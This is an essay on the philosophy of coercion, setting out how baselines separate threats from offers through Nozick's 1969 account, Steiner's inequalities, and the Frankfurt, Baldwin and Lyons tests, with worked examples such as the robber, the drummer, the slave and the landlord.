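# Defining threats and offers by a baseline outcome

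## Conditional proposals and why they need a baseline

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they accept. Both definitions need an outcome to compare against, which philosophers call the baseline. The term comes from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Coercion*, an article for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kiener ranks Nozick's article as the most important modern contribution to the subject.

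People usually don't notice the baseline because they assume the same one. A woman walking home normally keeps both her money and her health, so a man who makes her choose between them is threatening her. But when more than one baseline is available, the same proposal can be a threat relative to one and an offer relative to another, even though its consequences don't change.

### One form for threats and offers

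In this literature, a proposal is a conditional statement by one party (P) about what it will do if another party (Q) does or does not do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion gives the basic form of a threat as "P will bring about C if and only if Q does A". In a robbery, A is the victim keeping the money and C is the robber injuring the victim. But a shopkeeper's terms fit the same form, where A is the customer paying the price and C is the shopkeeper handing over the goods.

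The wording of a proposal doesn't settle whether it is a threat or an offer, because an "if and only if" statement can always be rephrased. "I will hurt you if and only if you keep your money" is logically equivalent to "I will leave you unhurt if and only if you hand it over", which sounds almost like a favour. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* makes the same point with a bookseller who phrases the sale of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* as a demand to pay or be denied the book. It argues that most people will still call the sale non-coercive, because the buyer ends up no worse off than before the seller spoke. Even identical words can be a threat in one case and an offer in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Your money or your life" comes first from a man in a back alley and then from a pharmaceutical company selling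 a life-saving drug.

So the classification has to depend on some fact outside the proposal. To find it, the encyclopedia splits the proposal into its two halves. The robber's comes apart like this:

- If she keeps her valuables, he will harm her.
- If she hands them over, he will not.

And a holiday salesman's like this:

- If the customer pays, he will provide the holiday.
- If the customer does not pay, he will provide no holiday.

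Only one half of each pair will take effect, depending on what Q chooses. If anything moves Q, it is her preference for one of P's two responses over the other. (If she has no preference, the encyclopedia treats the proposal as an offer too weak to tempt anyone.) To tell whether a proposal is a threat or an offer, we compare the half containing the response she likes less with the baseline. People who keep their valuables don't normally get hurt for it, so the robber's less welcome half leaves the passer-by below the baseline, and his proposal is a threat. People who don't pay for holidays normally don't get them, so the salesman's less welcome half leaves the customer at the baseline, which makes the proposal an offer.

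### Steiner's three inequalities

The political philosopher Hillel Steiner proposed a compact version in 1975, which Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, sets out in order to criticise it. It uses three quantities, all measured by how desirable the outcome is to Q:

- *a* is the value of complying, given the proposal.
- *b* is the value of refusing, given the proposal.
- *n* is the value of the course of events Q would have faced if P had made no proposal.

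A proposal is an offer when complying would leave the recipient better off than the baseline and refusing would leave them at the baseline (a > b = n). It is a threat when either choice would leave them below the baseline, but refusing would be worse (n > a > b). It is a throffer, a mixture of the two, when complying would leave them above the baseline and refusing would leave them below it (a > n > b).

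Suppose the passer-by is carrying 100 and would consider the injury as bad as losing 5,000. If her ordinary walk home is set at zero, then n = 0, a = −100 and b = −5,000, which is the order for a threat. If the holiday costs 1,000 and the customer thinks it is worth 1,200, then a = 200 while b and n are both 0, which is the order for an offer. In Stevens's example of a throffer, the person gets ten dollars for doing A and is killed for not doing it. If doing A involves no loss in itself and the harm is again valued at 5,000, then a = 10, n = 0 and b = −5,000.

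The drug company example shows that whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on n. Suppose the drug costs 100 and the untreated illness is as bad as the robber's injury. Then a = −100 and b = −5,000 for the patient, as for the passer-by, and she has the same reason to pay, since a − b is 4,900 in both cases. But without the company's proposal she would have stayed ill, so n = −5,000 and the proposal is an offer.

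In one of Stevens's own cases, a highwayman points a gun at a traveller and says he is going to kill her. Some time later, with the gun still at her head, he says "Your money or your life". By then she expects to die, so her baseline n has dropped to −5,000 and the second statement counts as an offer. Stevens accepts this uncomfortable result. But the inequalities don't specify when to measure n, so anyone who rejects the result can set the baseline to before the highwayman drew his gun, where n = 0 and the proposal is a threat.

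Stevens rejects the scheme partly because it doesn't allow for bad offers, such as a handful of beans for a cow, where refusing is better than accepting. A looser rule avoids this problem by dropping the comparison between a and b. A proposal is a threat when b is below n, and an offer otherwise. This makes throffers a special kind of threat, as does the encyclopedia's test.

### The drummer

In the cases so far, the baseline was at least easy to name. Now suppose a neighbour drums every evening and asks you for 50 to stop. Quiet is worth 100 to you. If a free quiet evening counts as zero, paying gives you −50 and refusing gives you −100, so paying leaves you 50 better off than refusing.

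He might love drumming and would carry on even if nobody paid him. Or he might have no interest in drums, and bought a kit to collect the 50 after noticing how thin the wall was. The payoffs of paying and refusing are the same in both cases, but the evening you would have had if he could not have asked for money is worth −100 with the enthusiast and 0 with the schemer.

| Proposal | Comply (a) | Refuse (b) | Baseline (n) | Result |
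|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber | −100 | −5,000 | 0 | threat |
| Drug company | −100 | −5,000 | −5,000 | offer |
| Holiday salesman | 200 | 0 | 0 | offer |
| Ten dollars or death | 10 | −5,000 | 0 | throffer |
| Drummer, for pleasure | −50 | −100 | −100 | offer |
| Drummer, for the fee | −50 | −100 | 0 | threat |

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which threats work, says that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. In both, the parties settle on a price for avoiding the outcome that is worse for both.

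Steiner defines n as what would have happened if P had made no proposal, which causes a problem in the last row of the table. If the schemer has already bought the kit and forgets to ask tonight, he would probably drum anyway to wear you down. Then n is −100, and his scheme counts as an offer. To get n = 0, we have to imagine that he could not ask, not just that he did not. The legal scholar Einer Elhauge calls this a contrived threat, meaning a threat of an act that would not have occurred if no threat could have been made.

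Versions of the drummer appear in several fields. The philosopher Michael Gorr discussed a case in which Smith watches television, which disgusts Jones, and proposes to change his habits for a fee. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Gorr counts this as coercive, and as the notes describe the case, Smith's reasons for watching play no part in it. Economists discussed the schemer when debating Ronald Coase's 1960 claim that, if bargaining costs nothing, the parties to a nuisance will reach an efficient arrangement whichever of them the law favours. Medema (2014), in *The World(s) in the Model(s)*, credits Stanislaw Wellisz with the 1964 objection that such bargaining encourages people to threaten new nuisances to collect bribes. The dispute ran through the 1970s, and Medema, in *‘A magnificent business prospect . . .’* (2014), finds that economists'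 verdicts on Coase's claim depended on the assumptions they had built into their models.

### Which outcome to use

Steiner's n is a predictive baseline, which depends on what would have happened, or was likely to happen, without the proposal. The main rival is a moral baseline, which depends on what the recipient is owed or ought to receive. The two differ most sharply in Nozick's case of a slave owner who proposes to skip a customary beating in return for a service.

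Moral and predictive baselines also differ in the drummer case. If you have a right to quiet, the moral baseline is 0 and both drummers are threatening you. If people have a right to drum at home, the moral baseline is −100 and both are making offers. A predictive baseline distinguishes the enthusiast from the schemer regardless of who has which rights, whereas a moral baseline does so only if the right itself depends on motive.

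Bargaining theorists use a disagreement point, what each party receives if they reach no agreement. Models of extortion use a default outcome, what happens if the would-be extorter makes no threat. Both serve as baselines, and defining either one requires deciding what to hold fixed.

### Coercion, extortion and blackmail

These words overlap, and people often use them loosely. Coercion is the broadest term. Kiener defines it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions, so it includes locking someone in a cell as well as the robber's demand. Most philosophers since Nozick have focused on threats, and most hold that a threat the victim defies is only attempted coercion.

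Accounts of coercion differ on whether coercion must be wrongful. On moralised views, an employer who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not coerce the employee, but one who threatens to fire an employee for refusing sex does. On non-moralised views, a police officer who tells a man to drop his gun or be shot coerces him just as a robber coerces a passer-by, and whether the officer may do so is a separate question.

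Extortion is narrower. It means demanding something under a threat of harm made to obtain it. The United States federal definition, in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), distinguishes extortion from robbery by the owner's consent. A robber takes property against the owner's will, whereas an extorter gets the owner to consent through the wrongful use of force or fear. The definition also covers officials who abuse their office to collect payments, which *Robbery, Extortion, and Bribery in One Place*, a Congressional Research Service summary, compares to bribery.

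In law, blackmail is typically a demand backed by a threat to do something lawful, such as revealing a true secret. In ordinary speech it means hush money, though the encyclopedia article *Blackmail and Extortion* notes that people often use "blackmail" and "extortion" interchangeably. England's *Theft Act 1968* defines the offence more broadly, as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made for gain or to cause loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes both that he has reasonable grounds for it and that menaces are a proper way to reinforce it.

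Neither statute mentions a baseline. They use the words "wrongful" and "unwarranted" instead. The scheming drummer fits the general definition of an extorter well enough, but whether he fits the federal one depends on what "wrongful" means and whether noise through a wall counts as force or fear.

### What hangs on the classification

Calling something a threat does not show that it is wrong. *On the moral objection to coercion* (2015) gives the example of a coach who threatens to make latecomers run laps. Similarly, a prosecutor may normally induce a defendant to plead guilty to one crime by threatening to indict her for others, if there is good reason to think she is guilty of those too. Both threats seem permissible because the threatened acts are permissible.

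Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer affects what follows when Q gives in. If someone coerces a patient into agreeing to an operation, the consent is invalid. If someone coerces a man into damaging a car, he is less to blame, and perhaps not to blame at all. On the usual view, offers have neither effect, though a minority of philosophers think some offers coerce. Similarly, courts can set aside a contract for economic duress if it was made under illegitimate commercial pressure.

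How serious the threat must be depends on what is at stake. Kiener points out that threatening to break someone's window unless he kills a third person may well wrongfully interfere with him, but would do nothing to excuse the killing. Some theorists conclude that no single concept of coercion covers all these uses.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer also affects whether to refuse it on principle, even when giving in would be better in the short term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts coercers with bad weather. People's responses to storms don't affect whether storms occur, but a would-be coercer has less reason to try if they expect the victim to refuse. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds that giving in to extortion encourages others to extort you, while a successful bargain encourages others to trade with you.

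This shifts attention from the single choice to the policy behind it. A policy is a general rule for responding to proposals, and others may predict it before they decide whether to make one. For example, if a household is known for paying drummers to stop, its neighbours have a reason to start drumming. A policy-relative test therefore classifies a demand by whether a reputation for complying with demands of that kind leaves an agent better or worse off.

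Prediction can convey a conditional proposal even when nobody says anything. An acausal demand is a demand between agents who cannot communicate or affect each other but can predict each other's choices. Agent A might work out that agent B will do something A hates unless A behaves in a certain way, and that B has predicted how A will respond. Because no message is sent, there is no event to remove when asking what would have happened without the proposal. One could imagine that B was unwilling to do harm, or that B could not predict anyone, but these two assumptions might not give the same baseline n.

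## Nozick's account of coercion

The choice between a predictive and a moral baseline goes back to Nozick's 1969 article, "Coercion". Nozick cared about coercion because of its connection with freedom, but he didn't think coercing someone was the same as making them unfree. A man who doesn't know the police will catch him if he robs a bank is unfree to rob it, yet nobody has coerced him. And a bluffer can coerce you out of doing something that you were free to do all along, since he couldn't have carried out his threat. So Nozick looked for a separate set of necessary and sufficient conditions for "P coerces Q".

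### The conditions

Nozick started from five conditions that the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had proposed. He amended most of them and added two, according to *Coercion: Nozick*, a 2026 handout for an ethics course. In the table, A is the act that P's threat is meant to deter, such as the passer-by keeping her money.

| Hart and Honoré | Nozick |
|---|---|
| P knowingly threatens to bring about some consequence if Q does A. | P knowingly threatens to bring about some consequence, or have it brought about, if Q does A. |
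| The threat makes A a substantially less attractive choice for Q. | The threatened consequence makes A a substantially less attractive choice for Q. |
| P makes the threat to get Q not to do A, and intends Q to recognise it. | Part of P's reason for choosing the consequence is that it makes A worse for Q. |
| Q does not do A. | Q does not do A. |
| P's words or deeds are part of Q's reason for not doing A. | Part of Q's reason for not doing A is to avoid the consequence or make it less likely. |
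| – | Q knows that P has made the threat. |
| – | Doing A and suffering the consequence would leave Q worse off than not doing A. |

The conditions describe stopping someone from acting, but Nozick meant them to cover making someone act too.

Most of the changes respond to a particular case. Suppose P shouts that Q will die if he takes another step, meaning that P will shoot him. Q notices a loose rock overhead, takes the shout for a friendly warning and stands still. Hart and Honoré's conditions all seem to hold, but Q was only being careful, so Nozick requires Q to know that P has threatened him. According to the handout, Nozick may not have needed this requirement, because a speaker whose hearer doesn't recognise the threat has only tried to threaten him, just as a chairman whom nobody hears has only tried to open the meeting.

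Suppose Q understands the threat but stops because he doesn't want to upset P. P's words are part of Q's reason for stopping, which satisfies Hart and Honoré's condition, but Q isn't trying to avoid being shot. Kiener describes a similar case in which a robbery victim thinks the gun is a fake and hands over the money out of pity.

Hart and Honoré also assumed that P wants Q to comply. Nozick pointed out that someone might make a threat just to see how people react. In the handout's version, a robber has bet that his victim will refuse to pay, and fully intends to kill him if he does refuse. If the victim pays, the robber has coerced him and lost the bet. So Nozick asks why P attached the consequence to A, whether or not P hopes that Q will give in. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified list of his conditions that keeps the aim of stopping Q.)

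This condition also separates threats from warnings. Suppose an employer tells his staff that he will close the business if they vote for a union. He is threatening them if he would rather stay open and has committed himself to closing in order to frighten them. If he would rather close than run a unionised firm, and is only letting them know, this is a warning. An employer who really would close but announces it to sway the vote is harder to classify. Nozick's condition seems to make this a warning, because the employer's reason for closing has nothing to do with making a union vote less attractive. The handout marks the case as disputed. The two drummers differ in the same way, since only the schemer drums because it makes refusing to pay worse.

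Nozick draws the last condition from an example in which a man tells a talkative companion that he will turn off his hearing aid if she says another word. She has a good reason to stop, since there is no point in talking to someone who can't hear. But if she carries on, she ends up no worse off than if she had stopped, and Nozick doesn't think the man has coerced her into silence.

"Substantially" is vague, probably unavoidably. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, proposes that complying must be better than refusing by more than some threshold, so a − b must be large enough. For the robber's victim the gap is 4,900, which is above any sensible threshold. Zimmerman also imagines someone threatening to throw ink on a $200 white blazer unless its owner pays $199. Here the gap is one dollar, and he admits he has no clear intuition about whether an owner who pays has been coerced.

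### The normal course of events

These conditions all rely on the idea of a threat, so Nozick still had to distinguish threats from offers. He used the "normal or natural or expected course of events" as his baseline.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that all three adjectives are ambiguous, because each can be read as a prediction or as a standard. A teacher can expect her pupils to cheat, meaning that she predicts it, and still tell them she expects honesty, meaning that they ought to be honest.

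Nozick's example of a drowning man shows how much the choice of baseline matters. A rescuer proposes to pull the man out in return for his entire fortune. This is a threat to leave the man worse off than normal if people normally rescue each other for free, but an offer if they normally leave each other to drown. Lyons (1975), in *Welcome Threats and Coercive Offers*, notes that Nozick also thought readers who believe in a duty to rescue for free would judge the proposal a threat. Presumably, Lyons adds, they would do so even if this particular rescuer would ordinarily have let the man drown. In that case, the word "expected" no longer refers to prediction.

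### The slave and the addict

Nozick gave two cases in which the predictive and moral baselines differ. In the first, an owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day he proposes to skip the next morning's beating if and only if the slave performs a task. Suppose a day with neither the beating nor the task is worth 0, the beating −100 and the task −30. Then complying gives a = −30 and refusing gives b = −100. The slave can predict a beating, so the predictive baseline is −100 and the proposal is an offer. Morally, nobody should be beating him, so the moral baseline is 0 and the proposal is a threat. (He shouldn't be a slave either, which would raise the moral baseline further, but the proposal would still be a threat.) Nozick uses the moral baseline here, because a slave who does the task to escape a beating seems plainly coerced.

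In the second case, a drug supplier normally sells an addict a dose for $20. Today he refuses the money and will hand over the drug only if the addict beats someone up. Zimmerman's version keeps the usual price and adds a disagreeable task. Suppose the dose is worth 100 to the addict, the task is as bad as losing 50, and going without the drug is worth 0. The usual sale leaves him with 80. Now he gets 30 if he complies and 0 if he refuses. On the predictive baseline of 80, the proposal is a threat. But if the supplier morally ought not to sell drugs at all, the moral baseline is 0 and the proposal is an offer. Here Nozick uses the predictive baseline, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

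Nozick contrasts the supplier with a stranger who approaches the addict after the police have arrested the usual dealer. The stranger, who had nothing to do with the arrest, proposes to supply the drug in return for the same beating. Without the stranger, the addict would get nothing, and nobody owes the addict anything, so the proposal is an offer on both baselines.

| Proposal | Comply (a) | Refuse (b) | Predictive baseline | Moral baseline | Nozick's result |
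|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave owner | −30 | −100 | −100 (offer) | 0 (threat) | threat |
| Usual supplier, price plus task | 30 | 0 | 80 (threat) | 0 (offer) | threat |
| Stranger, task only | 50 | 0 | 0 (offer) | 0 (offer) | offer |

The supplier's row depends on how much of the situation the moral baseline corrects. Zimmerman describes the morally required course of events once as the supplier providing no drug, and once as the man not being an addict. If the man would value being free of the addiction at more than zero, refusing leaves him below both baselines, so both classify the proposal the same way. The example therefore works only if we correct the supplier's behaviour and leave the addiction in place. The slave case doesn't have this problem, because any moral improvement to the slave's situation makes the proposal look more like a threat.

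### Letting preference choose the baseline

When the two baselines conflict, Nozick uses "the course of events that the recipient of the action prefers". The slave would rather not be beaten at all, and the addict would rather buy his dose on the usual terms. In the inequalities, n is therefore the higher of the two baselines. So a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient below either baseline, and an offer only if refusing it would leave him below neither.

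Zimmerman explains why preference should decide the baseline by connecting it to freedom. Once the passer-by is looking at the gun, she wants to hand over her money. But she would rather not face the choice at all, and her action is unfree because this wish is frustrated. On this view, the right baseline is the situation the victim would have liked to stay in.

The slave would probably welcome the proposal, because he would rather do the task than take the beating. Stevens points out that Nozick himself describes offers as welcome and threats as unwelcome, which should make this proposal an offer. Stevens and Zimmerman both call it a coercive offer. Nozick could reply that the slave welcomes the proposal only compared with his usual morning, and that the dispute is over whether to use that comparison.

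Gorr (1986) objects in *Toward A Theory of Coercion* that coercion is not an essentially moral concept and that the recipient's preferences should determine the baseline in every case. He asks why these preferences, if they matter when the predictive and moral baselines diverge, should matter any less when the two coincide.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people can want almost anything. Suppose a month's electricity is worth 80 to a customer and costs 30, and the company says it will cut her off if she doesn't pay. People who don't pay for electricity normally lose it, and nobody thinks they are entitled to keep it, so both of Nozick's baselines are 0. Refusing would leave her no worse off than either baseline, so the company's terms are an offer. But she would most like free electricity, worth 80. If that is the baseline, the company is threatening her, and so is every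 employer who proposes to fire people for not working. A theory that finds coercive threats in most ordinary commerce fails to explain the difference between threats and offers.

Gorr did try to limit which preferences count. They must concern what P might do, not what P might fail to do, so a shopkeeper doesn't threaten people by not giving his goods away. Q's objection to P's act also doesn't count if Q objects solely because the act rules out something else Q wants from P. This second limit might exclude the electricity case, since the customer presumably minds the disconnection only because it stops the supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes say that it is hard to tell what Gorr would conclude, but that his limits probably don't exclude some ordinary transactions. And if Smith's television proposal is coercive, as Gorr holds, then the drummer who plays for pleasure is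 making a threat too, just like the schemer.

Nozick's own rule avoids the electricity problem because it uses preference only to choose between the predicted outcome and the morally expected one, both of which are already fixed. When the two are the same, preference plays no role. I think this is a good reason to prefer his rule to Gorr's, but it doesn't fully answer Gorr's question.

 

A customer who would rather not choose between paying for electricity and sitting in the dark has a frustrated wish not to face the choice, just as a coerced person does. If that wish is what makes coercion bad, something besides preference must explain why hers doesn't count. An obvious candidate is what people may reasonably expect for free. Alan Wertheimer later built his theory on a moral baseline of this kind.

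According to Kiener, Lyons objects that a subjective preference shouldn't decide which baseline to use. The case of an addict who is trying to quit supports Lyons. The addict may sincerely prefer that nobody sold him drugs, but still give in whenever the supplier comes round. Under Nozick's rule, the moral baseline then applies, so the demand that he beat someone up becomes an offer, even though it affects him exactly as before.

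Lyons uses a different test, which Zimmerman quotes. A proposal is coercive if P knows that Q is rationally reluctant to make the trade, and one of two further things is true:

- Q knows that he has a right to get what P is proposing on easier terms.
- Q knows that P would have provided it on easier terms if the chance to trade had not come up.

This test keeps both baselines, so we don't have to choose between them. The slave has a right not to be beaten even if he doesn't do the task, and the addict knows that he would otherwise have got his dose for $20. The test also covers a case of Lyons's own, in which P has owed Q money for so long that Q no longer expects repayment, though he still has a right to it. P now proposes to repay Q if he does a disagreeable task.

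The drawback is that the test depends on what Q knows. Lyons accepts that P may wrong Q without coercing him if Q mistakenly thinks he isn't entitled to easier terms and doesn't think P would ordinarily offer them. A slave who has come to believe that his owner is entitled to beat him seems to be in this position. Nozick's rule handles this case better, since the slave still prefers not to be beaten.

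Price rises are a problem for both Nozick's and Lyons's accounts. The handout gives the example of a shop that has sold bread for 10 lira all year and then raises the price to 15. A regular customer who values a loaf at 20 used to gain 10 by buying it, and now gains 0 if she refuses. Nozick's rule therefore counts the price rise as a threat, although most people would call it a worse offer. Stevens takes the same view of the drug supplier, who he thinks has only raised his price. If the customer can buy bread elsewhere for 10, refusing leaves her no worse off than before, so the price rise is not a threat. But the addict may have no other supplier, and the rule would still count every monopolist who raises a price as making a threat.

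Zimmerman objects to having two baselines. Coercion is normally wrong, and a theory of it should help explain why. Nozick can explain the wrong done to the slave by the owner's existing duty not to beat him. But the supplier had no duty to sell to the addict, so something else, such as the loss of freedom, must explain the wrong in that case. Zimmerman sees no reason to appeal to prior duties in the slave's case if loss of freedom can explain the addict's.

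Nozick later moved away from the two-baseline view. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he wrote that a worker who must work or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. Zimmerman finds it curious that Nozick now treated coercion as an essentially moral matter, after allowing in 1969 that a predictive baseline was sometimes enough. On the later view, the drug supplier probably doesn't coerce the addict, because the addict has no right to be sold drugs on any terms.

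### Force and failed threats

Nozick's definition covers only coercion that works through the victim's decision. A man who locks a woman in a cellar has made no proposal, so he hasn't coerced her in Nozick's sense. Kiener explains that this restriction is appealing because a person who gives in to a threat has still acted, which raises questions about consent and blame that don't come up when someone pushes her over.

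In practice, though, force and threats often serve the same purpose. Police officers tell a prisoner to move and drag him if he won't. Prisons hold people with both walls and penalties for escaping. The political philosopher J. R. Lucas had called imprisonment the paradigm form of coercion three years before Nozick's article, and several later writers also counted direct force as coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that force is usually a poor way to make someone perform a particular act, but it is often better than a threat at preventing one.

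Tying coercion to a particular act causes problems even with threats. Suppose P coerces Q into leaving town, and the only ways out are the train and the bus. If Q takes the train, has P coerced him into taking the train? Nozick raised several puzzles like this and left them unresolved.

The definition also excludes threats that fail, because Q must refrain from A partly to avoid the consequence. One argument for this success condition is that when the victim defies the threat, there is no coerced act to excuse and no consent to invalidate. Her defiance may also suggest that the threat was too weak to coerce anyone. But a robber does the same thing whether his victim is timid or stubborn, so there is little reason for a theory about what coercers do to separate the two cases. Grant Lamond, a legal philosopher, suggests calling the attempt "coercive" and keeping "coercion" for attempts that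 succeed.

Whether a proposal is a threat does not depend on the success condition. The passer-by's b is below her n before she decides whether to pay, and it remains below n if she refuses.

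## Predictive baselines: what would otherwise have happened

A predictive baseline depends on a forecast, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, there are different ways to make one. We could look at what has usually happened before, what the recipient expects, her situation just before the proposal, or what would happen without the proposer's contribution. All four methods give n = 0 for the passer-by, because she has walked home safely before, expects to do so tonight, is unhurt when the robber steps out, and would be fine without him. In other cases, the four methods give different baselines.

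### Past frequency

We compute n from past frequency by listing earlier occasions of the same kind and averaging what the recipient got. This requires no guesses about anyone's motives or beliefs, but we have to decide which occasions are of the same kind. The robber has never met the passer-by, so we have to use other people's walks home. Zimmerman thinks that what matters is what the passer-by could have done if the robber had made no proposal, not any history between them.

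In a 1973 reply to Nozick, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to using past frequency as the baseline because of price rises like the bread shop's. A butcher who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a worse offer, not threatening them.

### Frankfurt's subtraction baseline

Frankfurt's baseline is what the recipient would have without the proposer's intervention, meaning whatever the proposer says he will do. We compare that with what the proposal gives her. *Coercion: Frankfurt*, a handout from the same ethics course as the one on Nozick, calls this the subtraction baseline. The butcher's intervention is to sell the meat. The customer has no meat without it, and none if she refuses the new price. So b = n = 0, and the price rise is an offer regardless of what he charged last week.

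Stevens applies the same test to Nozick's drug supplier. The supplier's intervention is to hand over the drug, so an addict who refuses the proposal ends up where he would have been without the intervention. The proposal therefore counts as an offer, as Stevens thinks it should. He admits that under his own test, which asks what would have happened without the proposal, any monopolist's price rise counts as a throffer.

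Subtraction also handles the slave case without a moral baseline. If we remove the owner's intervention, nobody beats the slave, so n = 0 and the proposal is a threat. But suppose a magistrate tells an offender that he will not fine her if and only if she pleads guilty. She pays no fine without his intervention, so the test classifies this as a threat too, whereas Stevens regards it as an offer to waive a penalty. The test also does not distinguish the drummer who plays for pleasure from the schemer, because the evening is quiet without either man's drumming.

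The test has the opposite problem with benefits. A parent tells a child that she will get no pocket money if she keeps misbehaving. The parent's intervention is to hand over the money, and without it the child has none, so this comes out as an offer. Stevens thinks it is plainly a threat to withdraw a benefit. (It isn't obvious why he treats the parent and the drug supplier differently, since both have attached a new condition to something they used to provide on easier terms.)

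Frankfurt tried to deal with such cases by adding three conditions. Refusing to provide a benefit amounts to a threat when:

- the recipient can't readily get it from anyone else;
- she needs it to prevent a serious decline in her welfare, or to end a condition she finds undesirable;
- the proposer exploits this by demanding an unfair or improper price.

Stevens accepts the first condition, because someone who can get the same thing elsewhere has no reason to care whether this person provides it. He rejects the other two. Suppose P owes Q a million dollars and will repay it only if Q does him some service. P is threatening not to pay, even if Q is rich and doesn't need the money. An employer who tells an embezzler that she will lose her job unless she stops is also threatening her, although it is fair to require honesty in return for keeping a job. Zimmerman borrows a similar case from Lyons,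 in which a donor will stop giving to a college unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and is asking for something just, but Zimmerman still counts this as a coercive threat.

The third condition also makes the baseline depend on a moral judgment, because applying it requires deciding what is fair to demand in return. Under plain subtraction, the drug supplier's proposal is an offer. Under the three conditions, it is a threat if the addict depends on him and needs the drug, because beating someone up is an improper thing to demand. Even the butcher's proposal avoids being a threat only as long as he doesn't take improper advantage of having the customer in his power.

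### Baldwin and the target's expectations

In 1971 the political scientist David Baldwin proposed a baseline that, unlike those discussed so far, depends on the recipient's beliefs. In *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, he complained that his colleagues studied power almost entirely through punishment, and that they needed a clear way to tell punishments from rewards before they could compare the two. He compared a sanction with the position the target expected to be in at the moment the attempt to influence him began. An improvement on that position is a reward, and a loss relative to it is a punishment.

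On this view, a $100 bonus is not a reward to a man who expected $200, and a $100 pay cut is not a punishment if he expected to lose $200. A threat to punch someone next week means nothing to him if he knows he will be hanged at sunrise. "No bonus for you tomorrow unless you work hard today" is a threat the day before the firm usually hands out Christmas bonuses, but not the day after, when the worker expects no bonus anyway.

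The Christmas example is part of Baldwin's reply to Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about strategy in conflict. Schelling had concluded that threats and promises were aspects of the same tactic, since promising a reward for compliance implies withholding it otherwise. Baldwin answers that withholding a reward punishes someone only if they already expected it. He suggests the word "assurance" for a commitment neither to reward nor to punish. Someone can then promise a reward for compliance and merely assure the target that refusing will bring no reward.

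Baldwin says that the target's expectations should be measured before the proposal is made. The political scientist Robert Dahl had argued that a very large reward can work like a penalty, because once the target has got used to the idea of receiving it, he stands to lose it by refusing. Baldwin replies that this measures the target's expectations after the proposal has changed them. By that measure, any attractive enough offer would become a threat once the recipient had thought it over.

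Baldwin also warns observers against substituting their own expectations for the target's. Many Americans thought of their foreign aid as a reward, while many of the countries receiving it saw it differently. He considers his baseline easy to define but hard to establish in practice. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a third handout from the ethics course, describes Wertheimer's related test, based on how the recipient sees or feels the proposal. Wertheimer separates this from his statistical test, which projects the recipient's present position forward without the proposer's intervention.

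It seems right to separate a person's expectations from a forecast based on the facts, because people can be mistaken about their prospects. A traveller might wrongly believe that a bridge is about to close for good. If a man then demands money to let her cross, his demand is an offer relative to what she expects, but a threat relative to any forecast based on the facts.

### The landlord

Suppose a landlord demands 40 to leave a tenant's heating on tonight. A night without heating is as bad for her as losing 100. If she pays, a = −40, and if she refuses, he turns it off and b = −100. The heating would have been off anyway with probability q, so n = −100q.

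When q is below 0.4, n is higher than both a and b, and the demand is a threat. When q is between 0.4 and 1, the demand is a throffer, because paying leaves her better off than the baseline and refusing leaves her worse off. At q = 1, refusing leaves her no worse off than the baseline, and the demand is an offer.

| Chance of no heating anyway (q) | Baseline (n) | Steiner's inequalities | Stevens's test |
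|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | threat | threat |
| 0.2 | −20 | threat | throffer |
| 0.4 | −40 | borderline | throffer |
| 0.7 | −70 | throffer | throffer |
| 1 | −100 | offer | offer |

Stevens gets different results because he doesn't use a single n. He thinks we should compare each option, paying or refusing, with the same option in the absence of the proposal. Without the proposal, the tenant would be at −40 − 100q if she handed over 40 anyway, and at −100q if she kept her money. The proposal makes paying more attractive whenever q is above 0, and refusing less attractive whenever q is below 1, so it is a throffer for every q between 0 and 1.

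Steiner's dividing line corresponds to something the tenant cares about. When q is below 0.4, she would rather the landlord had never come to the door, and when it is above 0.4, she is glad he did. The line is the price divided by the loss, so the landlord lowers it by asking for less. At q = 0.3, reducing the demand from 40 to 25 turns the threat into a throffer.

At every value of q, paying is 60 better than refusing.

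### Making harm routine

The landlord has some control over q. Suppose the heating has always run every night until November, when he turns it off on 27 nights out of 30 without explanation. On the afternoon of 1 December he asks for 40 to leave it on. In October this would have been a threat. Now the tenant expects a cold night with a probability of about 0.9, so n = −90 and the demand is a throffer. If he had turned the heating off every night in November and intended to keep doing so, the demand would be an offer.

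The result also depends on how we measure. Over the past year, the heating has been off on about 7% of nights, so n is about −7 and the demand is a threat. If we measure only just before he knocks, the heating is on, so n = 0 and the demand is again a threat, but he could avoid that result by switching the heating off on his way up the stairs. With Baldwin's baseline, he might only have to convince the tenant that the boiler was about to fail.

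So a proposer can turn a threat into an offer by first making the harm routine. The landlord's preparation may even pay for itself, since he saves on fuel.

Baldwin describes the same manoeuvre using Schelling's example in which A tips a boat to make B row. Schelling called this a threat, but Baldwin says A is punishing B to lower B's expectations, so that B will see A's later promise to stop as a reward. Zimmerman discusses a political version from Lyons, in which a dictator who wants his subjects to do disagreeable work takes away all their civil liberties, then returns them one at a time in exchange for the work. Each bargain is an offer when compared with the situation the day before.

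American constitutional law may give governments a reason to do something similar. Simons (1989), in *Offers, Threats, and Unconstitutional Conditions*, defines a government threat as a proposal to leave a citizen who rejects an objectionable condition worse off than she would otherwise be. He argues that courts should review threats affecting constitutional rights as strictly as direct penalties, and pure offers less strictly. If "otherwise" refers only to a forecast of what would happen, a government could abolish a benefit, wait for people to get used to life without it, and then restore it on conditions that would have faced stricter review before.

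### Replies, and the problem of the date

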